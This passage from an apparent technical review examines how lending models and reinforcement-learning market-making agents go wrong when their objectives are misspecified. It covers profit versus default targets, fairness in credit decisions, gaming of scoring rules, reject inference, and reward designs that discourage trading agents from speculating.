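| Immigrant minus native-born | +£570 | −2.5 percentage points |
| Older minus younger | +£348 | −14.4 percentage points |
| Female minus male | −£10 | −8.3 percentage points |

The lender earned £197 from a marginal native-born applicant and nearly four times as much from a marginal immigrant. It earned about twice as much from older applicants as from younger ones. Both gaps are statistically significant but imprecise. The standard errors imply 95% ranges for the gaps of roughly £230 to £910 for immigrants and £28 to £668 for older applicants. None of the gaps in default is statistically significant, which fits the idea that examiners held all groups to the same standard on default, the outcome that affected their pay.

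Dobbie and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say this confirms that the examiners' decisions were unbiased on the short-run measure. For older applicants, the estimate is consistent with a default rate anywhere from 35 points lower to 6 points higher, and prejudice would produce a large negative gap. The evidence is better for immigrants, whose estimated gap is close to zero, though that estimate is no more precise.

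The examiners also turned away people who were more profitable than the typical customer. Compared with the most lenient fifth of examiners, the next fifth rejected 8.5 more applicants in every 100. This reduced defaults by 2.3 percentage points but cut profit by £29 per applicant, or about £340 for each extra person rejected. Rejecting people at random would have cost the lender less, because it earned £267 from the average borrower.

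Prejudice is a less natural explanation here, because immigrants usually met examiners of their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves. The researchers also found that, at the same predicted default risk, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrant applicants and £24 higher for older applicants than for others. They suspect that these groups had less cash to absorb a sudden expense, but lacked the income and spending data to test this.

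### What a long-run target might earn

Dobbie and colleagues then trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict long-run profit. To compare it with the examiners, they let it choose which applicants to reject among those the most lenient examiners had approved. With the same 8.5-point increase in rejections, the algorithm would have raised profit by £38 per applicant, whereas the stricter examiners lowered it by £29. The comparison is fairly convincing because everyone in it received a loan, so the researchers could observe the profit.

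Their larger estimates need more caution because they cover applicants who never borrowed, whose profits are unknown. In a working paper with the same title, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) put the gain from using the algorithm at 58% per applicant for marginal decisions and over 30% across all applicants. The published version keeps the decision rule but revises the gains to 61% (£163) at the margin and 21% (£55) overall. To fill in the missing profits, the researchers assumed that the algorithm predicts true profit perfectly and that examiners had no useful information beyond the data. They then used predicted profits to compare the examiners' decisions with the algorithm's, which favours the algorithm that made the predictions.

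The gain also reflects two changes at once, because an algorithm replaced the examiners and long-run profit replaced early default as the target. When the researchers gave an algorithm the examiners' own task of avoiding early defaults, it cut the default rate by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the examiners. Some of the extra profit may therefore come from better prediction, so a lender that already uses a default model shouldn't expect to gain 21% by changing the target.

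A lender that trains on profit over a longer period, such as two years, must use loans that are at least that old, and those borrowers may differ from today's. If it includes newer loans, their histories will be incomplete. Dobbie and colleagues' data ended in February 2015, so they could follow someone who applied in May 2012 for almost three years but someone who applied in December 2014 for only a few months. A lender might get a label sooner by combining early repayment with early signs of repeat borrowing, but it would then have to check that these signs predict long-run profit equally well for different groups.

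### Customer lifetime value

Some lenders already use a long-run target called customer lifetime value. *The Gendered Algorithm* (Smith, 2025) describes it as the expected revenue from interest, fees and continued use, minus the costs of acquiring and serving the customer. Smith interviewed 25 leaders, data scientists and investors at companies that lend through smartphone apps in low- and middle-income countries. Two large companies named lifetime value as a key part of their credit assessment.

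The following made-up customers each borrow six times a year and pay 10% interest on each loan. Each costs the lender 20 a year to serve, and the calculation also subtracts expected losses from default.

| Customer | Interest | Late fees | Expected loss | Lifetime value over one year | Value without late fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows 100, pays on time | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Borrows 100, often late | 60 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 15 |
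| Borrows 200, pays on time | 120 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The late payer has the highest risk but is worth more than the punctual customer with the same loans. Leaving late fees out of the target reverses that order but doesn't correct for loan size, so the customer who borrows 200 still ranks far above the equally reliable customer who borrows 100.

Smith argues that such a target may favour men. Interviewees said women were more reliable payers but received fewer and smaller loans. They associated larger loans and late payments more often with men. Women made up 20% to 30% of borrowers at two lenders in India and about 35% at one in Kenya. The split was closer to even in Mexico and the Philippines.

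Interviews cannot establish the size of this effect, or even that lifetime value caused any of the gap. No company gave Smith raw data. Interviewees also said that fewer women applied, partly because fewer had smartphones, and Smith could not tell whether women were offered smaller loans or chose them. Smith therefore writes only that lifetime value "may be a contributing factor".

Some evidence suggests that women's lifetime value to a lender depends on what it sells. Smith cites an International Finance Corporation report in which 63% of financial technology companies with products tailored to women said that women had a higher lifetime value than men, compared with 38% of companies without such products. The two groups of companies may differ in other ways, but a customer's low lifetime value could partly reflect a product designed for other borrowers.

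Smith also describes women's better repayment as a sign of market inefficiency, but this compares average borrowers, and averages can mislead. In Dobbie and colleagues' data, the gap between immigrant and native-born borrowers was only £102 on average, compared with £570 at the margin. To know whether lenders are missing profitable women, we would have to measure the profit on the women they narrowly rejected.

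### Evidence from peer-to-peer lending in China

Smith cites a peer-to-peer lending platform in China to show that profit targets can disadvantage women. When the platform began using machine learning to help set interest rates, women's rates reportedly rose because women were less sensitive to price, even though the algorithm did not rate them as riskier. The original study is *Fintech and Gender Discrimination* (2023), by Chu, Sun, Zhang and Zhao. Smith does not say how much women's rates rose.

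As Smith describes it, the finding is about the price of loans, so it doesn't show that a lifetime-value model would approve fewer women. It does describe a clear conflict between lender and borrower. If a customer will accept 20% interest as readily as 15%, a model that maximises revenue will charge 20%, whatever the customer's risk.

Other research on Chinese platforms has mixed findings on women's access to credit. *Gender Discrimination In Online Peer-To-Peer Credit Lending* (2017) found that women were more likely than men to get funding and defaulted less, but paid higher interest rates. *Gender Animus Can Still Exist Under Favorable Disparate Impact* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2022) found that women were 3.97% more likely to get funding than men whose loans had the same actual rate of return. A study for the Asian Development Bank Institute (ADBI) also found that women's loans had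 lower default rates and higher expected profits, but found no measurable effect of gender on funding. These comparisons between men and women can't isolate the effect of changing a model's target.

### Three different complaints about a lending model

A lending model can hurt the firm, as a default model would if it copied the UK examiners and turned away profitable customers. It can benefit the firm at the borrower's expense, for example by selecting people who will pay late fees. It can also benefit both and still break a fairness rule. From the firm's standpoint, only the first model has a misspecified objective. The other two may be doing exactly what their owner wants, in which case the objection is to the owner's goal.

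Whether a lending model's objective is misspecified depends on what the lender includes in its goal. If a lender has decided not to profit from customers in difficulty, a model that does so has departed from the business goal, as has a model that breaks a law the lender means to obey. If the lender wants the fee income from those customers, the model matches its goal, although customers and regulators can still object.

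Using gender data can produce a model that benefits both lender and borrowers but breaks a rule. Suppose that women and men with identical credit files have default risks of 6% and 10% respectively, that half the applicants are women, and that the lender's cutoff is 7%. Without gender data, a model estimates everyone's risk at 8% and rejects them all. Adding gender data leads it to approve the women, which benefits them and the lender, while the men are still rejected. Yet the model now treats people with identical files differently because of their gender. According to Dobbie and colleagues, discrimination against women in lending is illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom even when it rests on accurate statistical beliefs.

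*Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) summarises a study by Ovchinnikov, Stephanie Kelley, David Hardoon and Adrienne Heinrich, which suggests that responsibly collected data on protected characteristics can reduce discrimination and raise profit. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* explains that banning the collection and use of gender data increased discrimination against women in the study's simulations. Lenders also lost profit because they turned away applicants who would have repaid. The researchers used a large public dataset but simulated the legal regimes, so the result does not show how real lenders would respond to a change in the law.

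The UK study measures more directly how much an algorithm loses when it cannot use such characteristics. When Dobbie and colleagues removed nationality, age and gender from the profit algorithm, its gain in the comparison with stricter examiners fell from £38 to £33 per applicant. The same restriction reduced the algorithm's advantage over the examiners in avoiding default from 2.5 percentage points to 1.6, a larger proportional loss.

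Removing a characteristic is one way to define fairness. Another is equal opportunity, which requires qualified women and qualified men to have the same chance of approval. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), a study of a micro-lending platform, uses this standard. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would all repay, but the lender has limited funds and requires a lifetime value of at least 40. If 30 of the women and 60 of the men reach that level, the model approves 30% of the women and 60% of the men. These decisions fail the test if "qualified" means that an applicant would repay, but they pass if it means having a lifetime value of at least 40, because the model then approves every qualified applicant. A lender that changes its training target should therefore define "qualified" separately for its fairness test.

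### Profit alone or profit with borrower outcomes

The case for a long-run profit target is that it matches the firm's goal more closely and can widen access to credit. Examiners at the UK lender had held immigrant and older applicants to a higher standard, and a rule based on long-run profit would have lowered it. Dobbie and colleagues also found no evidence that borrowers with the same predicted profit earned the lender different amounts depending on their nationality, age or gender. At this lender, at least, a rule that increased long-run profit would also have treated applicants more equally.

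The case for adding borrower outcomes starts with the study's measure of long-run profit, which was the borrower's payments minus the money the borrower received. Each extra pound of profit therefore came from the borrower. The marginal immigrant borrower, who earned the lender about £767, repaid that much more than he or she had borrowed. The loans may still have been worth it, for instance if they prevented an eviction or a lost job, but the lender's accounts don't measure those benefits. Dobbie and colleagues say that the welfare effects of high-cost credit are largely unknown and do not estimate them. Their finding is good evidence that the lender passed up profit, but much weaker evidence that the people it rejected were worse off.

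One way to include the borrower is to subtract expected harm from expected profit and approve a loan only if

$$E[\text{profit}] - \lambda\,E[\text{harm}] > 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight the lender puts on a pound of harm. Suppose a loan has an expected profit of £80, including £60 in late fees, and the lender treats the fees as the harm. With $\lambda = 1$, the loan is worth £20 and goes ahead, just as it would if the lender left late fees out of the target. With $\lambda = 1.5$, it is worth −£10 and the lender refuses it. The loan records can't supply the right weight, because it reflects how much profit the firm is willing to give up.

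Refusal may not help the borrower, though. Someone who would have struggled with the fees might have been better off with a loan without fees than with no loan. If the model controls only approval, a harm penalty can protect people only by refusing them loans, so the lender may do better to cap the fees and let the model maximise profit under the cap. To find out whether borrowers benefit, the lender would need to follow both the applicants it approved and those it refused, and record outcomes such as later missed bills or new debts elsewhere. The comparison between lenient and strict examiners could then be used to estimate the effect on borrowers, as it was for profit.

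## Why do credit scores change meaning once people act on them?

A credit score summarises how borrowers with similar recorded characteristics repaid in the past, and using the score can change how those characteristics relate to repayment. Lenders may stop checking what the score leaves out, and borrowers may learn how to raise it. Lenders also see repayment only from the people they approve, which limits what the next model can learn. The evidence on lenders comes from real mortgages, but borrowers' behaviour was studied in a field experiment that paid cash rewards instead of making loans.

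### Lenders who stop looking beyond the score

Suppose that 100 mortgage applicants have the same credit score and that 20 of them would default. A loan officer interviews everyone and turns away 15 of those 20. Of the 85 who get a loan, 5 default, so a model fitted to these loans assigns the score a default risk of 5.9%. If the lender later drops the interviews and approves all 100, the default rate is 20%. The applicants haven't changed, but the model now underestimates their risk by more than two-thirds.

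Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that something like this happened to American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records). The detailed results here come from their 2009 draft of the same title and may differ from those in the published article. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised, or pooled and sold to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), but they could not verify "soft" information, such as a loan officer's suspicion that the borrower was about to lose a job. Two loans with the same reported figures therefore fetched the same price. This meant that a lender gained nothing from paying to interview borrowers if it sold the loans, whereas a lender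 that kept its loans benefited from spotting the bad ones.

The researchers used a database that covered over 90% of securitised subprime loans. The credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores. The faster decline among low scores fits the theory, because soft information should matter most for borrowers who look weak on paper.

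Next, they fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average. The inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used the model to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the gap kept growing. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

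| Defaults missed, in percentage points | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted to all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model that also knows later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model helped but did not solve the problem, even though the refitted versions used information that lenders did not have at the time. A lender in 2006 could not have known the two-year default rate on loans made in 2005, let alone the path of house prices to 2008.

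Falling house prices clearly explain part of the failure. When the researchers added house prices to the refitted model, about 59% of the error remained for 2005 loans and 40% for 2006 loans. But falling prices do not explain the earlier errors well, because the national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

As the theory predicts, the errors also grew as credit scores fell and loan-to-value ratios rose, and from 2003 they were larger for loans with little documentation. As a check, the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average error was indistinguishable from zero.

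The main weakness is that the researchers did not know how much each lender securitised. They compared years rather than lenders, so another change over the same period that affected weak borrowers most could have produced some of the pattern. They examined two other explanations. Cheaper funding might have led lenders to accept riskier people, but interest rates should then have become more varied, and they became less so. Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores before applying. Their scores should then have dropped soon after they got the loan, but such drops were more common among people with high scores, for whom the model's errors were smaller.

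Rajan and colleagues present their result as an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that past statistical patterns can break down when a policy change leads people to behave differently. They warn that using more years of historical data may make a model that predicts loan defaults worse, because the data mixes loans made under different incentives.

### Borrowers who learn what raises the score

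Lenders that operate through smartphone apps often score applicants on how they use their phones, which borrowers can easily manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months testing one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The researchers built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls made and texts received. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead. In some weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents)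 for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change that behaviour.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income or some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or to one designed to withstand manipulation. They also randomised whether participants saw the formula.

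The method assumes that people weigh the reward for manipulating their behaviour against its cost. Let $\beta$ be the reward per unit of each behaviour. Changing a single behaviour by $d$ units from its normal level costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$ in effort and money and earns $\beta d$, so the person gains most by choosing $d = \beta/c$. With rewards measured in US cents, the researchers estimated the cost parameter $c$ at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.480 for outgoing calls. A reward of half a cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 14 extra texts but make only one extra call.

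With several behaviours, a matrix $C_i$ replaces $c$, and person $i$'s behaviour under the rule becomes $x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$. If $y_i$ is the payment the person should receive, the method chooses the rule that minimises

$$E\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta'(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right].$$

An ordinary regression leaves out the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$. Including it penalises larger weights, because putting more weight on a behaviour gives people more reason to fake it. If everyone faked by the same amount, the designer could lower the constant $\alpha$ and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls because people differ in their ability to game the rule. In Nairobi, someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found gaming about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

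For the income rule, the robust method cut the penalty on each outgoing text from 0.395 cents to 0.107 cents and dropped incoming texts. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to fake. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics tested.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no rewards for changing it | 3.66 | 3.74 |
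| Rule in use, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly more accurate than the robust rule on the training data, so a developer making the usual comparison would have chosen it. Disclosing the standard rule's formula raised its error by 23%. The robust rule's error, when its formula was disclosed, was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's.

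The experiment shows convincingly that people respond to a scoring rule and that a designer can anticipate some of the response. It gives weaker evidence of how much a lender would gain. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The researchers' model also overestimated the harm from disclosure, predicting that it would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78. Secrecy also worked fairly well, but only over a period of weeks, and nobody in the study had months to probe the rule as the fraudster did.

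Income and intelligence also differ from repayment because people don't change them by using a phone differently. By contrast, an applicant who builds up savings to impress a lender may actually become more likely to repay. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) acknowledge in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, that their model does not cover behaviour that affects the outcome itself.

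Many firms deal with gaming by retraining the model on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how this can fail, in which the model kept switching between two bad rules. The first rule put a heavy weight on an easily faked behaviour, so people faked it. The retrained model dropped that behaviour and relied on others, which people then faked. Because they had stopped faking the original behaviour, it became informative again, and the next model returned to it. Each model fitted its own training data well but performed terribly in use. In a simulation from an earlier version of the paper, training on data from all previous rounds eventually approached a stable rule, but only after about a thousand announced rules. A lender that has to wait a year or more for repayment data could never do this.

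### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose 2,000 people with short credit histories apply for loans of 1,000. Loan officers approve 400 of them, mostly people with steady jobs, but do not record job stability as the reason. Of the 400, 20 default. Of the 1,600 rejected applicants, 320 would have defaulted.

| | Applicants | Would default | Default rate |
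|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Rejected | 1,600 | 320 | 20% |
| All | 2,000 | 340 | 17% |

A model trained on the approved loans estimates the risk at 5%. If the lender earns 10% on a good loan and loses 60% on a bad one, it breaks even at a default rate of 14.3%, so it approves all 2,000 applicants. It expects to earn 65 per loan but loses an average of 19, for a total loss of 38,000, compared with a profit of 26,000 on the original 400 loans.

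A lender that underestimates a group's risk will discover the mistake when the loans go bad, but it may never discover that it has overestimated the risk. If a model estimates the default risk of self-employed applicants at 18% when it is really 9%, the lender rejects them all and collects no evidence that could correct the estimate. Over time, this tends to make a lender too cautious about the groups it knows least.

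Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and using these estimates in training. One approach, augmentation, gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. In the example, each approved applicant would count five times, and the estimated risk would still be 5%. Augmentation assumes that approved and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics repay equally often, which is false whenever loan officers act on something they do not record. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews the empirical studies of augmentation and reports that none found a significant improvement.

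Another approach assigns a label to each rejected applicant. In self-learning, a model trained on approved loans labels the rejected cases it predicts with the most confidence, and the lender then retrains on both. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) uses different training procedures for labelling and for the final model, and reports better results than earlier methods on a real credit dataset. But self-learning can still repeat the original error, because a model that estimates the risk at 5% will label most of the 1,600 rejected applicants as good.

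The economist James Heckman developed a method meant to account for the unrecorded reasons directly. It models approval and repayment together and allows the same hidden factors to influence both, which requires an assumption about how those factors are distributed. The method is much more reliable if something affects approval but not repayment, such as the chance assignment of applicants to lenient or strict examiners at the UK lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied.

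Lenders sometimes trust checks that cannot detect the problem. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. Nobody observed whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the exercise can show that the model agrees with past decisions but not whether either was correct. The paper still concludes that the earlier rejections were based on data and that the results strengthen confidence in using the scorecard for new kinds of applicants.

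The direct solution is to approve some rejected applicants at random. If the lender in the example picks 100 of the 1,600, it should see about 20 defaults. Each of these loans represents 16 rejected applicants, so the estimated risk for the whole group becomes $(20 + 16 \times 20)/2{,}000 = 17\%$, which is correct. The lender doesn't need to assume anything about the loan officers' reasons.

At a default rate of 20%, each test loan loses 40 on average, so a test of 100 loans costs about 4,000, far less than the 38,000 lost by trusting the model. But 100 loans give only a rough estimate of the rejected applicants' default rate, with a 95% range of about 12% to 28%. This rules out 5% but not the break-even rate of 14.3%. Approving 400 loans narrows the range to about 16% to 24% but costs 16,000. For the self-employed applicants, whose true risk is 9%, the test would make money, earning an average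 of 37 per loan.

Besides losing money on the test loans, the lender has to wait for them to mature, and some of the people it approves will end up with debts they can't repay. It can limit its losses and the harm to borrowers by testing mainly near the cutoff, where expected losses are small and the results are most likely to change a decision. Smaller test loans would also reduce losses, but people may repay small loans more reliably, so the results might not apply to loans of the normal size.

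### Drift or a wrong objective?

The mortgage and phone examples both count as drift, as does a recession that changes the relation between income and default. But the recession would have happened whatever model the lender used, whereas these changes happened at least partly because people acted on the score. Retraining on new data works well for drift caused by a recession, but less reliably when each new model causes another change.

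Researchers call this problem performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts it with ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that a model's predictions cannot alter the data. The alternative objective, called performative risk, is

$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises once the lender uses the model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training replaces $D(\theta)$ with historical data. A perfect optimiser with unlimited historical data would still choose the standard rule in the Kenyan experiment, and that rule would still do worse once people knew the formula. By this test, the objective was wrong. The robust method is an attempt to minimise performative risk instead.

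The Kenyan case is the clearest because the researchers randomised disclosure, so they know it caused the extra error. The mortgage case is more mixed. Investors' reliance on reported variables gave lenders a reason to neglect everything else, much as Goodhart's law would suggest, but securitisation also grew for other reasons, including strong investor demand. For a rating agency with a default model, much of this change was drift that it did not cause. The problem of rejected applicants can arise without drift, since the relation between characteristics and repayment may be stable, and data on a million more approved loans would still not show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

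Ignoring these effects can also make a lender overconfident. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses real credit data with simulated manipulation to test a method that gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When the ranges were set using data from before the manipulation, the share that contained the true value fell well below 90% as manipulation grew. A version that allowed for people's responses stayed close to 90%, but its ranges were wider.

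Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of American schools that predict which students will fail to graduate and then help them, which makes the predictions less likely to come true. In lending, acting on a prediction can make it more likely to come true. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out that refusing someone a loan may make that person more likely to go bankrupt.

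In such cases, even a model that minimises performative risk can have the wrong objective. Suppose a borrower has a 6% chance of default at an interest rate of 15% and a 14% chance at 20%, because the payments are harder to meet. The lender charges 20% to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. A prediction of 14% leads to the higher rate and a prediction of 6% to the lower one, so either prediction would be right, and accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. But on a loan of 1,000, ignoring funding costs and assuming a 60% loss on default, the lender expects to earn 105 at the lower rate and 88 at the higher one.

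The lender can avoid this by predicting the outcome of each possible offer separately and then choosing among the offers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that if a forecast influences the outcome only through the action taken, conditioning the forecast on that action stops it from affecting its own target. The borrower's risk is 6% at one rate and 14% at the other, whatever the model predicts. But to learn both numbers, the lender needs data on similar people who received different offers, and it will have very little if it always follows its score.

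## Why do market-making and hedging agents start to speculate?

A trading agent chooses its own positions, unlike a lender's model, which can only approve or refuse applicants. It may therefore find sources of profit that its designer never intended, usually bets on the direction of prices. A market maker is supposed to earn the spread, and a hedging agent is supposed to offset a risk the firm already has. But if the objective counts gains from price moves like any other profit, either agent can raise its score by holding a position that gains when the market rises. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, some of which replay recorded market data.

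### The two parts of a market maker's profit

The plain reward that Spooner and Savani tested is the agent's spread earnings plus its inventory multiplied by the change in the mid-price. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares and earns 1 from the spread. If the mid-price rises by 0.05, the inventory gains 5 and the reward is 6, but if it falls by 0.05, the reward is −4, even though market making contributes 1 in both cases.

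When the price is equally likely to rise or fall, inventory adds nothing to profit on average. An agent that maximises expected reward is then indifferent between holding 100 shares and holding none, so it has no reason to avoid the risk. Even a slight edge, real or spurious, gives it a reason to take a position. If the agent estimates a 52% chance of a rise, it expects 100 shares to gain 0.20 per step and 10,000 shares to gain 20, far more than the spread income of 1. When the reward is profit alone, the best policy is therefore to hold as much as the inventory limit permits. A few months of training data will contain many apparent edges that are due only to chance.

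The inventory term also records losses unrelated to betting, so deleting it would not solve the problem. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* measures these losses with markouts, which compare an order's execution price with the mid-price 30 seconds later. In its simulated markets, the spread is usually one tick (the smallest price step), so an order at the best price should be worth about half a tick if prices stay stable. A simple rule that posted ten lots on each side had an average markout of 0.45 ticks when the other traders acted at random. The average fell to −0.06 once the simulation included traders who followed buying and selling pressure, because the market maker's orders often executed just before the price moved against it. An agent rewarded only for the spread would earn a reward for each of these trades and keep making them.

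### Dampening the gains but not the losses

Spooner and Savani tested two ways to make the inventory term less tempting. Symmetric dampening shrinks both gains and losses on inventory by a fraction $\eta$. Asymmetric dampening shrinks only the gains:

$$r = \Psi - \max(0,\ \eta\cdot\text{Inv}\cdot\Delta m),$$

where $\Psi$ is the plain profit. The table applies the three rewards to the 100 shares, with $\eta = 0.6$.

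| Reward | Price rises by 0.05 | Price falls by 0.05 | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Symmetric dampening | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric dampening | 3 | −4 | −0.5 |

Under symmetric dampening, a position with a positive expected gain under plain profit still has one, at 40% of the size. The agent's reward also includes only 40% of its losses to better-informed traders. Under asymmetric dampening, the 100 shares add 2 to the reward when the price rises and subtract 5 when it falls, so the position increases the expected reward only if the chance of a rise is above 71%. For rises and falls of equal size, the general threshold is $1/(2-\eta)$.

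Spooner and Savani trained agents on about 120 days of 2010 order data for each of ten securities and tested them on the following 40 days. They divided each day's profit by the average market spread to compare securities with different prices. The table gives their results for three of the ten, in tens of thousands of spreads, with the standard deviation of daily profit in brackets.

| | Plain profit | Symmetric dampening | Asymmetric dampening |
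|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 (155.3) | −11.8 (214.2) | 13.9 (10.6) |
| Vodafone | 6.7 (37.3) | 8.9 (93.1) | 9.6 (6.9) |
| Santander | 39.6 (255.7) | 27.4 (155.9) | 5.8 (13.2) |

Asymmetric dampening raised average profit for five of the ten securities and lowered it for the other five, but it reduced the standard deviation of profit for all ten, by 64% to 97%. The averages under plain profit are mostly noise. With 40 test days, even Santander's 39.6 is only about one standard error above zero. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that asymmetric dampening makes profits steadier, but little evidence that it makes them larger.

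Symmetric dampening increased the standard deviation for nine of the ten securities, and Spooner and Savani conclude that it made the flaws of the plain reward worse. This fits the arithmetic above, since the agent had as much incentive to bet as before and its reward fell less when a bet failed.

They also varied $\eta$ for HSBC. The agent's positions began to shrink at about 0.05, and at about 0.1 it switched from large, one-sided inventories to small ones that stayed close to neutral. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 only increases the chance of a price rise needed to justify betting on one from 50% to about 53%, so the bets it eliminated probably rested on very weak predictions. Dampening also stabilised training. With plain profit as the reward, the standard deviation of the agent's reward kept growing during training, possibly because large swings in inventory value masked the small, regular income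 from the spread.

Spooner and Savani's final agent combined asymmetric dampening with a better description of the market. Its average position ranged from 1 to 229 shares, depending on the security, compared with 205 to 3,021 for a rule that always quoted at a fixed distance from the mid-price. It made money on seven securities, broke even on one and lost money on two. But some of the small positions may reflect inactivity. The agent placed orders of 1,000 shares, so an average position of one share suggests it hardly traded that security, and its profit there was close to zero. Lejmi's prediction-market agents had the same problem more severely, as they learned to stop quoting.

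These tests replayed recorded orders, so the agent's own trades could not move the price, and they left out fees and delays. Spooner and Savani argue that the agent's orders were too small to have mattered.

Whether a market maker that bets on prices has the wrong objective depends on the firm. Spooner and Savani note that an advanced market maker may hold inventory on purpose to profit from a clear trend, and they suggest matching the treatment of the inventory term to the firm's appetite for risk. Even a firm that allows such bets would want better evidence for them than a 53% chance.

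### Charging for inventory

The more common remedy is the inventory penalty, $\gamma|Q|$. Asymmetric dampening works much like an inventory penalty whose rate adjusts to the market. When the price is equally likely to rise or fall, dampening lowers the agent's reward by an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,|\text{Inv}|\,E|\Delta m|$ per step, which is 1.5 in the example, or 0.015 per share. If price moves double in size, so does this reduction. A fixed $\gamma$ doesn't adjust, so a value that suits either calm or turbulent markets will be too high or too low in the other.

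*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, criticises fixed penalties for a different reason. It argues that a market maker with plenty of cash can afford to hold more inventory than one whose wealth is mostly in shares, and that a penalty that doesn't account for this reduces profit. Its reward therefore includes a threshold set by the ratio of inventory value to cash. With a ratio of one, an agent that has 80,000 in cash may hold inventory worth up to 80,000 before the penalty applies. A second setting controls how heavily inventory above the threshold is penalised.

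The agent can reduce its inventory by quoting more attractive prices on the side it wants to trade, which is cheap but slow, or by sending a market order, which executes immediately but costs part of the spread. The reward subtracts the cost of these market orders, so the agent has to weigh that cost against the penalty.

According to the thesis, this reward outperformed other published designs in a simulated stock market, and a method that treated profit and inventory as two separate objectives did better still. The reward still allows speculation, because a bet below the threshold incurs no penalty. Selling a winning position also gives the agent more cash, which raises its allowance for the next bet. This design makes sense if the firm mainly worries about whether it can absorb a loss, but less sense if it does not want its market maker to bet at all.

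*Multi-Level Market Making* combines a fixed penalty with a forced sale. Its agent trades for ten minutes, makes a decision every 30 seconds and receives the reward

$$r = \frac{\text{cash} + \Delta V - \gamma|Q|}{M},$$

where cash is the money received or paid for trades during the step, $\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the inventory at the mid-price, $Q$ is the inventory at the end of the step and $M$ is the most the agent can have on order at once. At the end of the session, the agent must sell everything it still holds, or buy back everything it owes, with a market order.

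The middle term cancels out when the rewards are added up over the session, even though it seems to reward bets on the price. It is a form of potential-based shaping, which gives the agent earlier feedback without changing the best policy. Without this term, the agent would still have an incentive to speculate, because buying at 100 and selling at 101 would still earn it 1 in cash. Only the penalty and trading costs discourage such bets.

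In the main experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.01. If the paper measures prices in ticks, as it does for markouts, the penalty for holding one lot through all 20 steps is 0.20 ticks. The forced sale costs at least half a tick per lot when the spread is one tick, so it is the bigger deterrent to holding a position until the end. But it doesn't deter a bet that the agent opens and closes within the session, and the penalty for holding a lot for two steps is only 0.02 ticks.

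The paper reports that the penalty made profits less variable but lowered them on average. This would happen if part of the profit came from bets on the price, but an agent penalized for holding inventory may also trade less and so earn less from the spread. A firm would have to record profit by source to distinguish between these explanations.

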